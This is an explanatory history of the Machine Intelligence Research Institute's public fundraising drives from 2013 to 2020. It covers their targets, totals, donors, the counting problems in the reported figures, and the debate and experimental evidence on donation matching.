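# MIRI's annual public fundraisers from 2013 to 2020

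## What MIRI was and who gave to it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for its work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. From 2013 to 2019 it held one or two public fundraising drives a year, each with a start date, an end date and a running total. In November 2020 it announced that it would not hold a formal drive that year, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI published its goals and results as it went, so there is a fairly full record of how this small group funded research that few of its donors could judge.

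### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's website, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute began to work on that instead. Its early name for the goal was "Friendly AI".

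Until 2004 the institute was Yudkowsky alone, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, according to the research instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other future technologies. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on human reasoning, morality and AI for the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 used them to start LessWrong, a community site that the institute maintained. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), a serial work of fan fiction. The institute also built up a rationality training programme, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Yudkowsky's writing later turned out to have brought in most of the institute's larger donors.

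In December 2012 Singularity University, a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley, acquired the Summit. The institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with the university, and it became MIRI on 30 January 2013. It chose a general name partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI 2013).

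MIRI changed its work when it changed its name. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach would add much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige it could not match. Mathematics was also a practical choice because mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's view of why it mattered. MIRI planned to start with a series of small workshops at about $5,000 each, and perhaps to hire no new researchers until it knew better how to produce results. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

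The new course made MIRI more dependent on gifts. MIRI lost the Summit's income, which had come mainly from tickets. Some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality training moved to CFAR, as MIRI had planned. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that most of the proceeds from the sale of the Summit went into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team" rather than into daily operations.

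Four people wrote or ran most of the appeals. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. The organisation had reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly as much as it then sought in a whole fundraiser, and the Timelines chronology credits Muehlhauser with improving its standing among donors. Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, studied textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses to attend a workshop in 2013. He joined the staff the next year and succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015.

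Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012. When MIRI promoted him to chief operating officer in 2016, it noted that he had designed its fundraising infrastructure, including the live graphs that showed a drive's progress. He also posted the 2018 and 2019 appeals on LessWrong. Colm Ó Riain reported on the results at the end of the period, including a review of the 2019 drive on MIRI's blog. Bourgon is now chief executive, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Soares was president in October 2026, when Gioino (2026) profiled him for Fortune in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

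### How a drive worked

MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012) shows that the pattern was in place before the institute changed its name. It began with a match, which is a pledge by a large donor or a company to add money in proportion to what others give, usually up to a cap. Four donors (Jaan Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart) promised a dollar for every dollar given by 31 July, up to $150,000. The announcement had a progress bar from $0 to $150K, followed by a long list of what the institute had done in the past year and a shorter list of what it would do next. Donors who cared more about rationality training could earmark their gifts for CFAR, and anyone with questions could call a named staff member.

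The institute then publicized the appeal in its newsletter and on LessWrong. In the summer of 2013 it delayed the LessWrong post by about two weeks, partly to learn which of these channels its donors followed. It sent a reminder as the deadline approached. When *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) appeared on LessWrong, the total stood at $70,000, less than half the goal, and a reader announced a $1,000 gift in the comments. Such announcements became a custom. The gifts announced in 2013 ranged from $10 to $5,000, and some donors urged others to mention small gifts too, hoping to make it easier for more people to join in.

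Donations tended to come late in a drive. One donor who commented on *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011) remembered that the drive had raised less than $30,000 about two weeks before it reached $125,000. That figure is from memory, but the 2012 drive also went from less than half of its goal to all of it by 29 July. If the goal looked doubtful, the institute could extend the deadline, as it did in the winter of 2012, from 5 January to 20 January.

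Donors were matching gifts to MIRI well before 2013. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans backed a larger matching challenge, and MIRI then held two drives a year.

| Drive | Goal | Total reported, including any match |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn–Evans challenge, December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
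| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | $143,049 |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | $230,000 |

All five drives met their goals (MIRI, *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!*, 2011; MIRI, *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!*, 2011; Muehlhauser, *August 2012 Newsletter*, 2012; MIRI, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!*, 2013). Together they raised about $1.17 million, including at least $515,000 from the people who pledged the matches. Few people gave. The winter drive of 2011–12 had 101 donors (MIRI, *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed*, 2012), which works out at about $1,400 each.

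In four of these five drives the goal was the cap on the match, so it reflected what a few wealthy supporters had offered rather than what the institute needed. For the later drives, a funding target means a sum named in advance and tied to a stated plan. MIRI's goal of raising $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015 comes closer to this, because Muehlhauser linked it to hiring researchers and holding more workshops. He also called it a "stretch" goal that MIRI might well miss.

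Runway is how long an organisation could keep spending from its reserves if no more money came in. A charity with $600,000 in the bank and costs of $100,000 a month has six months of runway. Off-fundraiser giving is whatever arrives outside the dates of a fundraiser, such as a monthly donation or a large cheque in April. Depending on how much arrives this way, a fundraiser can do poorly in a good year or well in a poor one.

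### The donors of 2013

Muehlhauser's fundraising instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) is the best source on who supported MIRI at the start of the period. It covers March 2013 through February 2014, because gifts to a winter drive often arrived in February.

| Source | Amount, March 2013 to February 2014 |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
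| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, with employer matching | about $690,000 |
| Investling, in kind | $89,000 |
| Affinity card and similar schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

Employer matching is money a company adds to its employees' charitable gifts. The zero for grants does not include Google's free advertising programme for charities, which was worth $40,000 a month to the institute in 2012.

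Excluding the gift in kind, the total is about $1.57 million, and three men gave 56 percent of it. McCaleb, who had founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and created Ripple, the payment network behind XRP, gave a third of the total. Muehlhauser reported growth of about 75 percent over the year before. If that figure covers the same kinds of income, income the previous year was roughly $900,000, and without McCaleb's gift the rise would have been about a sixth. Muehlhauser warned against relying on the comparison because the earlier institute had sold conference tickets and kept joint accounts with CFAR.

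The $690,000 from everyone else was still the largest item, and the one public fundraisers could most plausibly increase. Small gifts also had a legal use, because an American public charity must get a sufficient share of its support from the general public, and a broad base of small donors lets it accept more from a few large ones.

To find out where its supporters came from, MIRI surveyed nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013. About 35 people replied. Twenty-one had first heard of MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four through his HPMoR, so about seven in ten had found it through his writing. Nearly all gave partly because they thought the mission was highly important. About half also mentioned excitement about the new technical research and its results, which suggests that the change of course in 2013 had not put these donors off.

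Muehlhauser concluded that it had "remained very difficult" to win donors who had not already spent a good deal of time with the ideas of communities focused on applied rationality, risks to human survival, and effective altruism. MIRI would therefore look for new donors within those communities. It would usually direct interested outsiders to them first, rather than ask for money straight away.

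The survey supports only part of this. It covered only people who had already given a lot, so it could not show how many outsiders had seen an appeal and decided not to give, or whether people who gave $50 had found MIRI in the same way. The claim about outsiders rests on MIRI's past attempts, and Muehlhauser gave no figures for them. Slight evidence against the claim came soon afterward, in 2014, when MIRI took in $171,575 during SV Gives, a one-day giving campaign in Silicon Valley. At least $61,330 of that came from outside its usual donor pool, but that amount includes prizes as well as donations, so it doesn't show how many new people gave or how many of them gave again.

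Effective altruism, the youngest of these communities, is a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some members practise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. MIRI wanted donations from software engineers, so the movement was a natural audience, and MIRI appealed to it early. Muehlhauser (2013) opened the newsletter for that summer's fundraiser by describing the movement and presented Friendly AI research as one way of practising it. He reported that MIRI had just spoken at the Effective Altruism Summit in Oakland, attended by a little over 60 people, and told readers that MIRI was "entirely supported by private funders like you".

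The same newsletter advertised for a grant writer. MIRI began applying for grants late in 2013, and by the following spring it had several applications pending but had received no money from them. Grants eventually came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was about nine times what MIRI had raised from all its donors in the year to February 2014.

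## What each drive asked for and raised

MIRI held ten public drives between the summer of 2013 and the end of 2019, one each summer and winter through 2015 and one a year from 2016. The totals below are those MIRI published when each drive closed or soon afterwards. Where MIRI later revised a total noticeably, the later figure is included too.

| Drive | Dates | Target or targets | Total | Donors | Matching money in the total |
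|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | Ended 15 August | $400,000 with match | $400,000 | "dozens" | Yes |
| Winter 2013–14 | Deadline 15 January; finished three weeks early | $250,000 match | About $400,000 (estimate) | – | Yes, $250,000 |
| Summer 2014 | Ended 15 August | $200,000 before match | Over $400,000 | 116 | Yes, $200,000 |
| Winter 2014–15 | 1 December to 10 January; finished 18 December | $100,000 before match | Over $200,000 | 83 | Yes, $100,000 |
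| Summer 2015 | Six weeks from 17 July | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5M; $3M; $6M | $631,957 | 263 | Employers only |
| Winter 2015 | 1–31 December | $150,000; $450,000; $1M; $6M | $351,298, later $328,148 | 175 | No match by MIRI's own donors |
| Autumn 2016 | 16 September to 31 October | $750,000; $1M; $1.25M | $589,248, later $595,947 | 251 | Employers only |
| December 2017 | Ended 31 December | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 | Yes, $300,000 plus employers |
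| 2018 | Five weeks to 31 December | $500,000; $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 | Yes, about 37% |
| 2019 | 2–31 December | $1M | $601,120 | Over 259 | Yes, $45,915 from Facebook plus employers |

The goals of the first four drives depended on the size of the match, so the totals don't show how much people would have given without a ceiling. The summer 2013 drive only just reached its goal. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reported that MIRI announced on Facebook a few hours before the deadline that it still needed $555, and that a donor gave exactly that eight minutes later. The winter drives of 2013 and 2014 reached their goals about three weeks early. When the first closed in December 2013, MIRI told anyone still choosing between MIRI and CFAR to give to CFAR. The second met its goal on 18 December, according to MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014).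 MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) explained that this goal was low partly because MIRI had already raised more than usual before December.

The total for winter 2013–14 is an estimate from the terms of the match. Peter Thiel offered to match donations one to one, but to give three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had given less than $5,000 before and now gave or pledged at least that much (MIRI, 2013). MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) counted ten of them. Together they must have given at least $50,000, which would use up at least $150,000 of the $250,000 match. Other donors then needed to give at most $100,000 to use up the rest, so the total with the match was at most $400,000. A second calculation gives a slightly higher total of about $425,000, based on the $250,000 average that MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and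 grant successes* (2016) reported for the previous five winter drives and the results of the other four.

From 2015, MIRI published targets tied to plans for hiring and spending, and a drive could exceed them. MIRI opened that summer's drive with five targets, the highest being $6 million (MIRI 2015). The drive passed the first two and beat the previous record by more than $200,000. The winter drive passed the first of its four targets and fell about $100,000 short of the second. The 2017 drive raised twice its highest target. The 2018 drive raised almost double the lower of its two targets but fell about $250,000 short of the higher one.

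Only the 2016 and 2019 drives missed their lowest target. MIRI raised 79 percent of that target in 2016 and 60 percent in 2019, when it set a single target of $1 million (MIRI 2019).

### From two drives a year to one

MIRI's winter drives had usually run into January, but the 2015 winter drive ended on 31 December. On the drive's LessWrong thread, MIRI (2015) said it was convenient to finish the year's drives before the year ended, and that the format might well change again in 2016.

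When it announced that drive, MIRI (2015) said that if donors gave $450,000, its staff could spend less time on fundraising in the coming year and might skip the summer drive. Donors gave less, but MIRI skipped the summer drive anyway. In 2016 it tried a single drive, from 16 September to 31 October, instead of the usual two.

MIRI tried holding a single drive in 2016 so that it could spend less of the year asking for money. MIRI (2016) advised people who usually gave in December to pledge early or to give outside the drive. It projected that the drive would bring in about four fifths of its donations, with the rest arriving between November and the following September. If the trial worked, MIRI thought it might hold one drive a year from then on, possibly in September.

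The 2016 fundraiser raised about as much as a summer drive. Progress was slow until the last week, which nearly doubled the total, and MIRI ended about $160,000 short of its lowest target. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), written eleven days after the close, gave two possible explanations for the shortfall: many donors were waiting for the end of the year, or support was falling significantly. If the missing money arrived by the end of the year, MIRI could treat its income as fairly stable and quickly use new donations to hire researchers. Otherwise it would need to build up a longer runway before it grew much.

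Donors had closed the gap by 22 December, and they gave about $430,000 that month, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). This was more than MIRI had received in December 2014 or December 2015, when it was running winter drives. It was also almost three times the roughly $150,000 that the September projection implied for donations outside the drive over the next eleven months. MIRI concluded that some existing donors had chosen to wait, rather than that a new group had appeared at the last moment. It also noted that public recommendations from community members may have prompted some of the gifts, so donors' waiting may not explain all of them.

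MIRI held its next drive in December 2017 and did not try an autumn date again, probably because, judging by the 2016 results, many of its donors were going to give at the end of the year whether or not a drive was running. The 2018 and 2019 drives also included Giving Tuesday, the charity day that follows American Thanksgiving, when Facebook matched some donations. After the 2019 drive, MIRI considered running a drive that would start in one year and end in the next, to give donors more flexibility after changes to US tax law. This schedule would have been similar to the one it used before 2015.

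### Why the totals are hard to compare

MIRI's summer 2014 fundraiser raised $400,000, with $200,000 from people who answered the appeal and $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, who had promised to match those gifts (MIRI (2014)). The summer 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 without a match. Soares (2015) explained in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the large donors who would normally have funded a match gave directly to the drive instead. The better comparison for 2015 is therefore the full 2014 total, including the match. Leaving out the 2014 match would suggest that giving had tripled in a year, when part of the increase came from including large donors' gifts in the 2015 figure.

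The drives without a match from MIRI's own donors still included some matching money. MIRI counted employer matches in its totals for summer 2015 and autumn 2016. In the winter 2015 drive, a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 given to MIRI through Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money from poker players.

From 2017, most of the matching money came from outsiders. MIRI (2017) told donors that its running total included $300,000 in projected matching funds. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* reports that matches of all kinds made up about 37 percent of the 2018 total. Donors themselves therefore gave roughly $600,000 that year.

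The published totals fell by 37 percent from 2018 to 2019, from $951,817 to $601,120. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that Facebook had matched $45,915. MIRI appears to have included that money in the 2019 total, because its claim that Giving Tuesday brought in a fifth of the total is correct only if the match is counted. Without the match, the 2019 drive raised about $555,000. MIRI did not publish a figure for employer matches that year, but if they were about the same as in 2018, a little over $62,000, then donors' own gifts fell by about 18 percent, and about 70 percent of the drop in the published totals came from a decline in matching.

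MIRI also counted some money before it arrived. The totals for both 2014 drives included expected employer matches and six months of each pledged monthly donation, and the 2016 total included pledges to give later that year. MIRI left out more than 850,000 units of Stellar, a new cryptocurrency with no stable price, donated during the summer 2014 drive (MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014)). That year MIRI switched to accrual accounting, which records income in the period it belongs to rather than when the money reaches the bank.

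Late gifts usually raised a drive's total after MIRI's first count. For 2019, the first count was more than $526,000 from about 240 donors (MIRI), and the total in the final review was about $75,000 higher. But MIRI (2016) lowered the total for the winter 2015 drive from $351,298 to $328,148 when it reviewed the year. Its only explanation was that it often made small corrections to its records.

Several drives have more than one published total. For 2016, MIRI reported $589,316 from 247 donors in November, $589,248 from 251 donors in December, and $595,947 the following March. For 2018, the published totals are $951,817 and, in the 2019 review, $947,000. MIRI had warned that the first total might change as it processed the last few donations. It later reported a combined $597,000 for the two 2014 drives, slightly less than its announcements at the time imply. None of these differences changes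 which drives met their targets.

The donor counts are less reliable than the sums raised. In 2019 MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and it had significantly more of them than in earlier years, perhaps because of new privacy laws in Europe and California. The fall from 348 donors to 259 is therefore partly due to the counting method. The two drives in 2015 had 263 and 175 donors, but the total for the year may be less than 438 because some people may have given to both.

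Many people gave to MIRI only outside its drives. In 2016, 251 of its 571 donors gave during the drive, so about 320 gave only at other times. Some of them were presumably the December donors MIRI had been waiting for.

### The drives' share of MIRI's income

MIRI's clearest published breakdown is for 2015, when it received $167,000 in grants, $960,000 through its two drives and $467,000 in donations outside them. The grants came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, which was distributing money from Elon Musk. The drives brought in 60 percent of the total and two thirds of the non-grant money.

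In January 2016 MIRI estimated that it had received about $1.3 million in 2015, including only $150,000 in donations outside the drives. That would have made the drives' share about three quarters. The later breakdown showed three times as much giving outside the drives. An early report can therefore be nearly right about a drive but give a poor idea of how much MIRI depended on it.

In 2014 the drives' share was lower. MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015) put total contributions at $1,237,557, and the two drives, including matches, provided a little under half. The rest included the money from SV Gives and about $150,000 that Thiel's foundation gave beyond its promised match.

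The share fell sharply in 2016, to 26 percent. Total income rose 44 percent that year, to $2,285,200, but the drive raised far less than the two 2015 drives combined. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, and Blake Borgeson gave $300,000. Much of the rest arrived in December, when there was no drive.

In 2017, MIRI received two large payments outside its fundraising drive. One donor gave $1.01 million in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, in May, and Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in October. Together they equaled about 90 percent of what that year's record drive raised from 358 donors.

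Except in 2017, MIRI's drives raised between about $590,000 and $960,000 a year. They raised around $800,000 in 2013 and $601,120 in 2019. The totals did not trend upward, though the early ones were capped. MIRI's costs grew from a budgeted $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. For 2020 it planned to spend about $6.8 million, roughly seven times the 2019 drive's $1 million target.

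### The cancelled drive of 2020

MIRI had told its supporters to expect a fundraiser in 2020, but its *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it would not hold a formal one. MIRI still welcomed donations but set no target or deadline.

MIRI (2020) gave two reasons for waiting to make its case to donors again. Its research was in transition, and it preferred to have firmer plans first. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, a line of unpublished work begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI had also already received a good deal of money that year.

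| Source | Received in 2020, as of the announcement |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 |
| Other contributors | About $1.1 million |

Open Philanthropy provided 69 percent of the total of nearly $6.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, provided 14 percent. The total was about $1 million less than MIRI expected to spend in 2020, so it could still use more donations. Its costs had risen to slightly more than $7.4 million, mainly because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But MIRI had started the year with enough cash to last 1.2 to 1.4 years.

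Earlier in 2020, according to Ó Riain's announcement, Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI its largest grant to date, $7,703,750 over two years. That was more than the ten drives from 2013 to 2019 had raised together, which was about $7 million including matches. The $1.1 million from other contributors suggests that smaller supporters kept giving without a drive, although MIRI did not break that figure down, and a few large gifts could account for much of it.

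MIRI's next drive was in December 2025. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, for a total of $3.4 million with the match, or 57 percent of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI called it its largest fundraiser, which is correct if matching funds are counted. Without them, the 2017 drive was larger, at around $2.1 million to $2.2 million from a similar number of donors. Early in 2026 MIRI also received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, together almost four times what the drive had raised.

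## Matching pledges from MIRI's own large donors, and why MIRI dropped them

Until 2015, MIRI built most of its drives around matching pledges from a few of its largest donors. For the summer 2013 drive, Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev pledged to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to a total of $200,000. MIRI advertised this as a chance for donors to double their impact.

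The offer gave people a reason to hurry. One reader who was about to start college wrote on LessWrong that, because of the appeal, they planned to open their first bank account quickly so they could give before the match ended. The last $555 reached MIRI on the final evening. MIRI had not told its supporters what Tallinn and the others would do with any unmatched money. By that evening this involved a few hundred dollars at most, but over the whole drive it involved $200,000, half of the published total.

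MIRI used one-to-one matches again in both of its 2014 drives. In the comments on the summer appeal (MIRI, 2014), one reader noticed the progress bar jump from about $80,000 and 99 donors to about $190,000 and 104 donors. Roughly five people had therefore given more than half of the $200,000 needed to use up the match, so large donors provided much of the matched money as well as the match itself.

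### Thiel's three-to-one offer

Peter Thiel's offer for the winter of 2013–14, capped at $250,000, was more complicated. He matched most donations one to one, but gave three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", who had to give or pledge at least $5,000. MIRI counted six months of a monthly pledge immediately, so pledging $834 a month was enough to qualify. Employer matching also counted toward the $5,000. A new donor could give $2,500, have an employer add $2,500, and draw $15,000 from Thiel, so that MIRI received $20,000, eight times the donor's own gift. A new donor whose contributions totaled $4,999 drew only $4,999 from Thiel, while one whose contributions totaled $5,000 drew $15,000.

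The table below illustrates how the cap and the two ratios worked together, assuming ten new large donors each gave the minimum.

| | Donors give | Thiel adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new large donors at $5,000 each, three to one | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Everyone else, one to one | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total under Thiel's offer | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Total if every gift had been matched one to one | $250,000 | $250,000 |

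With the higher ratio, donors would need to give only $150,000 instead of $250,000 to draw the full match, but MIRI would end up with $400,000 instead of $500,000. The higher ratio therefore helped only if donors were unlikely to give the full $250,000 by the middle of January. MIRI told donors that it did not expect to reach the cap unless many people used the three-to-one offer.

MIRI credited the drive's early finish to the three-to-one match, which it said had "worked even better than we hoped". It also said that ten new large donors was an unusually high number. Some donors said on LessWrong that the offer had affected their decision. One, who posted as Yvain, gave $5,000 "borrowed from future-Yvain's expected contributions to MIRI". Another gave $10,000 and wrote that the offer "came at a fortuitous time", just after the donor had started earning to give in Silicon Valley. A third,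 who usually gave only to MIRI, gave to CFAR that winter because MIRI's match was already full.

These comments are weaker evidence for the match than they first appear. Yvain had moved a gift forward from a later year, the second donor was already planning to give to MIRI, and the third was choosing between two charities. The drive may also have finished fast because Bitcoin and XRP had recently jumped in value, as MIRI pointed out when it invited gifts in them, so some supporters had more to give than usual. The effects of the match and the price rise can't be separated using a single drive with no comparison group.

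### Would the large donors have given anyway?

A donation match is counterfactual if the matching money would not have reached the charity without the smaller gifts. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, a blog post from December 2011, explained why most matches probably fail this test. GiveWell knew donors who were planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities, and it thought they would almost certainly agree to present those gifts as a match. It did not ask them, because it would have felt dishonest to tell people they could double their gift when the money was coming anyway. It also considered looking for a donor who would give only if others did, but every potential large donor it could think of would have been open to giving anyway.

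GiveWell called this "illusory" matching and guessed that it was the norm. It described two kinds of match that could be real. In coordination matching, a funder wants a particular project to happen and will pay part of the cost if others pay the rest. GiveWell thought this was rare and seldom worked out at a dollar for a dollar. In influence matching, the funder really would withhold the money, to draw other people's gifts to a charity the funder favours. GiveWell objected to this too, because a donor who responds lets someone else choose the charity and gives funders a reason to attach conditions to gifts they would have made unconditionally. It advised donors to pick the best charity they could find and ignore the match.

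In early 2015 Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism, reviewed the experiments on whether matches raise more money and found that they probably do, but by much less than people assume. He covered the large donor's side separately in a small survey. *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching* reported that a strong majority of respondents believed all matches were fully counterfactual. Kuhn therefore urged anyone offering a match to state where the unmatched money would go.

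MIRI conceded GiveWell's main point in July 2015. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* mentioned GiveWell's and Kuhn's doubts and acknowledged that "most of our large donors are happy to donate regardless". It added that matching tended to focus attention on what large and small donors were doing for each other, while MIRI preferred that they think about the projects their money could fund. MIRI announced that the summer drive would have no match and would instead show donors what MIRI could do at different funding levels.

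The behavior of MIRI's large donors fits that admission. Tallinn backed one match after another, which looks more like steady support than a series of separate deals. Thiel's foundation gave more in 2014 than its match required, and the usual matchers still gave in the summer of 2015, when there was no match. MIRI would probably have received much of the earlier matching money anyway, though perhaps not all of it, or not in the same year. One person who regularly set up matches for other charities commented on GiveWell's post that a successful match always led to a larger gift than the one first planned.

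More than twice as many people gave in the summer of 2015 as in the summer of 2014. AI risk had received far more public attention in between, so dropping the match may have had nothing to do with the increase. The 2015 drive does show that MIRI could run a large drive without a match. One donor who had already given about $15,000 to that drive set up a private match anyway, offering to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, and other donors claimed all five matches. On MIRI's LessWrong thread, the donor explained that the extra money was unlikely to go to MIRI soon otherwise, and hoped this would be "counterfactual enough for the donation-matching skeptics".

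### The case for matching

In the same announcement, MIRI still called its matches an excellent way to get donors excited and noted that the deadline created a sense of urgency. An employee of a public radio station described a similar experience in a comment on GiveWell's post, reporting that donations rose whenever the station announced a match on the air. The employee also said that some listeners waited for a match before giving, though if they were going to give anyway, the match changed only the date of their gifts.

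Jeff Kaufman, another writer on effective altruism, defended matching without relying on the claim that it doubles donations. *Participating in Donation Matching* describes a match as an invitation in which some people commit their own money to a cause and ask others to join them. He thought most donors enjoy giving as part of a group and don't care whether the matching money would have gone to the charity anyway, but that anyone who asks should get an honest answer. On MIRI's threads, donors posted their gifts and thanked one another, which suggests that its supporters enjoyed giving as a group.

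Even so, a donor who took "double your impact" literally could give to the wrong charity. Suppose someone thinks MIRI does 70 percent as much good with a dollar as another charity does. If a one-to-one match is real, a dollar to MIRI does 1.4 times as much good as a dollar to the other charity, so MIRI is the better choice. If the large donors would have given MIRI the same money anyway, choosing MIRI gives up 30 percent of the good the dollar could have done. Donors could not tell which was true unless MIRI told them what its large donors would do without the match.

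### What experiments have found

The best-known test of matching is a field experiment that Dean Karlan and John List published in 2007. They wrote to 50,083 past donors of an American political charity. Two thirds of the letters offered a match, according to *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021), which uses the experiment as an example. Karlan and List also randomly varied the match ratio (one, two or three dollars for each dollar given), the cap on the match ($25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or none stated), and the size of the gift that the letter suggested.

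Epperson and Reif summarised the results in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (2019). Without a match, 1.8 percent of people gave. The match raised this by 0.4 percentage points and the average amount per letter by 19 percent, not counting the matching money. Donors who were offered a match did not give significantly more than donors in the control group, so the increase came from extra donors. Two-to-one and three-to-one matches did no better than one-to-one, and the cap made no difference. In states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004, a match made people about 50 percent more likely to give, according to Kuhn's calculations, while in the other states it made almost no difference.

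In the summer of 2013, other donors gave about $200,000, enough to use up the match. If the match increased their giving by 19 percent, as it did for Karlan and List's donors, they would have given about $168,000 without it, so the match brought in about $32,000 more. That was its whole effect if Tallinn and the other three would have given their $200,000 anyway. If they would have kept the money, the effect was about $232,000. The match's effect therefore depends much more on what the large donors would have done than on how strongly everyone else responded.

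Later reviews mostly agree that matching modestly increases what donors give. Kuhn found seven field experiments, and the three he trusted most showed increases of roughly 20 to 50 percent. His overall estimate was about 20 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. Epperson and Reif found that most field experiments showed an increase in what donors themselves gave, though some showed none.

The newest review, *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025), gathered 137 estimates of price elasticity from 26 experimental papers. Price elasticity is the percentage change in donations divided by the percentage change in the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for each dollar that reaches the charity. A one-to-one match cuts that price from $1 to 50 cents. For matches, the average elasticity of the total that reaches the charity was −2.44.

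The total includes the matching money, so donors' own response is weaker than that elasticity suggests. If donors ignore a one-to-one match and give what they were going to give, the total still rises by 100 percent while the price falls by 50 percent, which is an elasticity of −2. At −2.44, the total would rise by 122 percent and donors' own gifts by about 11 percent. The paper also reports a simple average of −0.63 for donors' own gifts under matching, which would mean an increase of about 31 percent. Both conversions are rough, because the paper combines matches of different sizes and elasticities calculated in different ways. Clochard and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it made the overall response to price smaller. Still, the estimates of 11 and 31 percent fall on either side of Karlan and List's 19 percent.

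In most of these experiments, people could not choose whether to have a match. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kato (2026), in *Rebate versus Matching, Again*, tested whether choice matters. They asked 2,400 Japanese adults how much of 1,000 yen, about $7.50, they would give to charity. Some had a one-to-one match and others a 50 percent refund. Either way, a donor pays half a yen for each yen the charity receives. When people had to opt in, the match kept most of its effect, but the refund became much less effective. Sasaki and colleagues found that the people who chose the match tended to be those it influenced most. This is slightly encouraging for drives like MIRI's, where donors had to seek out the offer, but the sums in the experiment were tiny and came from the researchers.

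The evidence is less favourable to Thiel's higher ratio. Epperson and Reif reviewed field experiments on matching, and in every one where a match increased giving, a higher ratio brought no significant further increase. Kuhn advised against going above one to one and suggested spending the extra money on more one-to-one matches. But neither review covers an offer quite like Thiel's, which gave the higher ratio only to new donors who gave a large sum. The nearest case is an experiment in which Steffen Huck and colleagues matched opera-goers' gifts only if they gave at least €50. This did about as well as an ordinary match, mainly because the people who gave tended to give more than €50 anyway. Thiel set his threshold at $5,000, which few new donors would have given otherwise, so his offer may have had more effect on the size of gifts.

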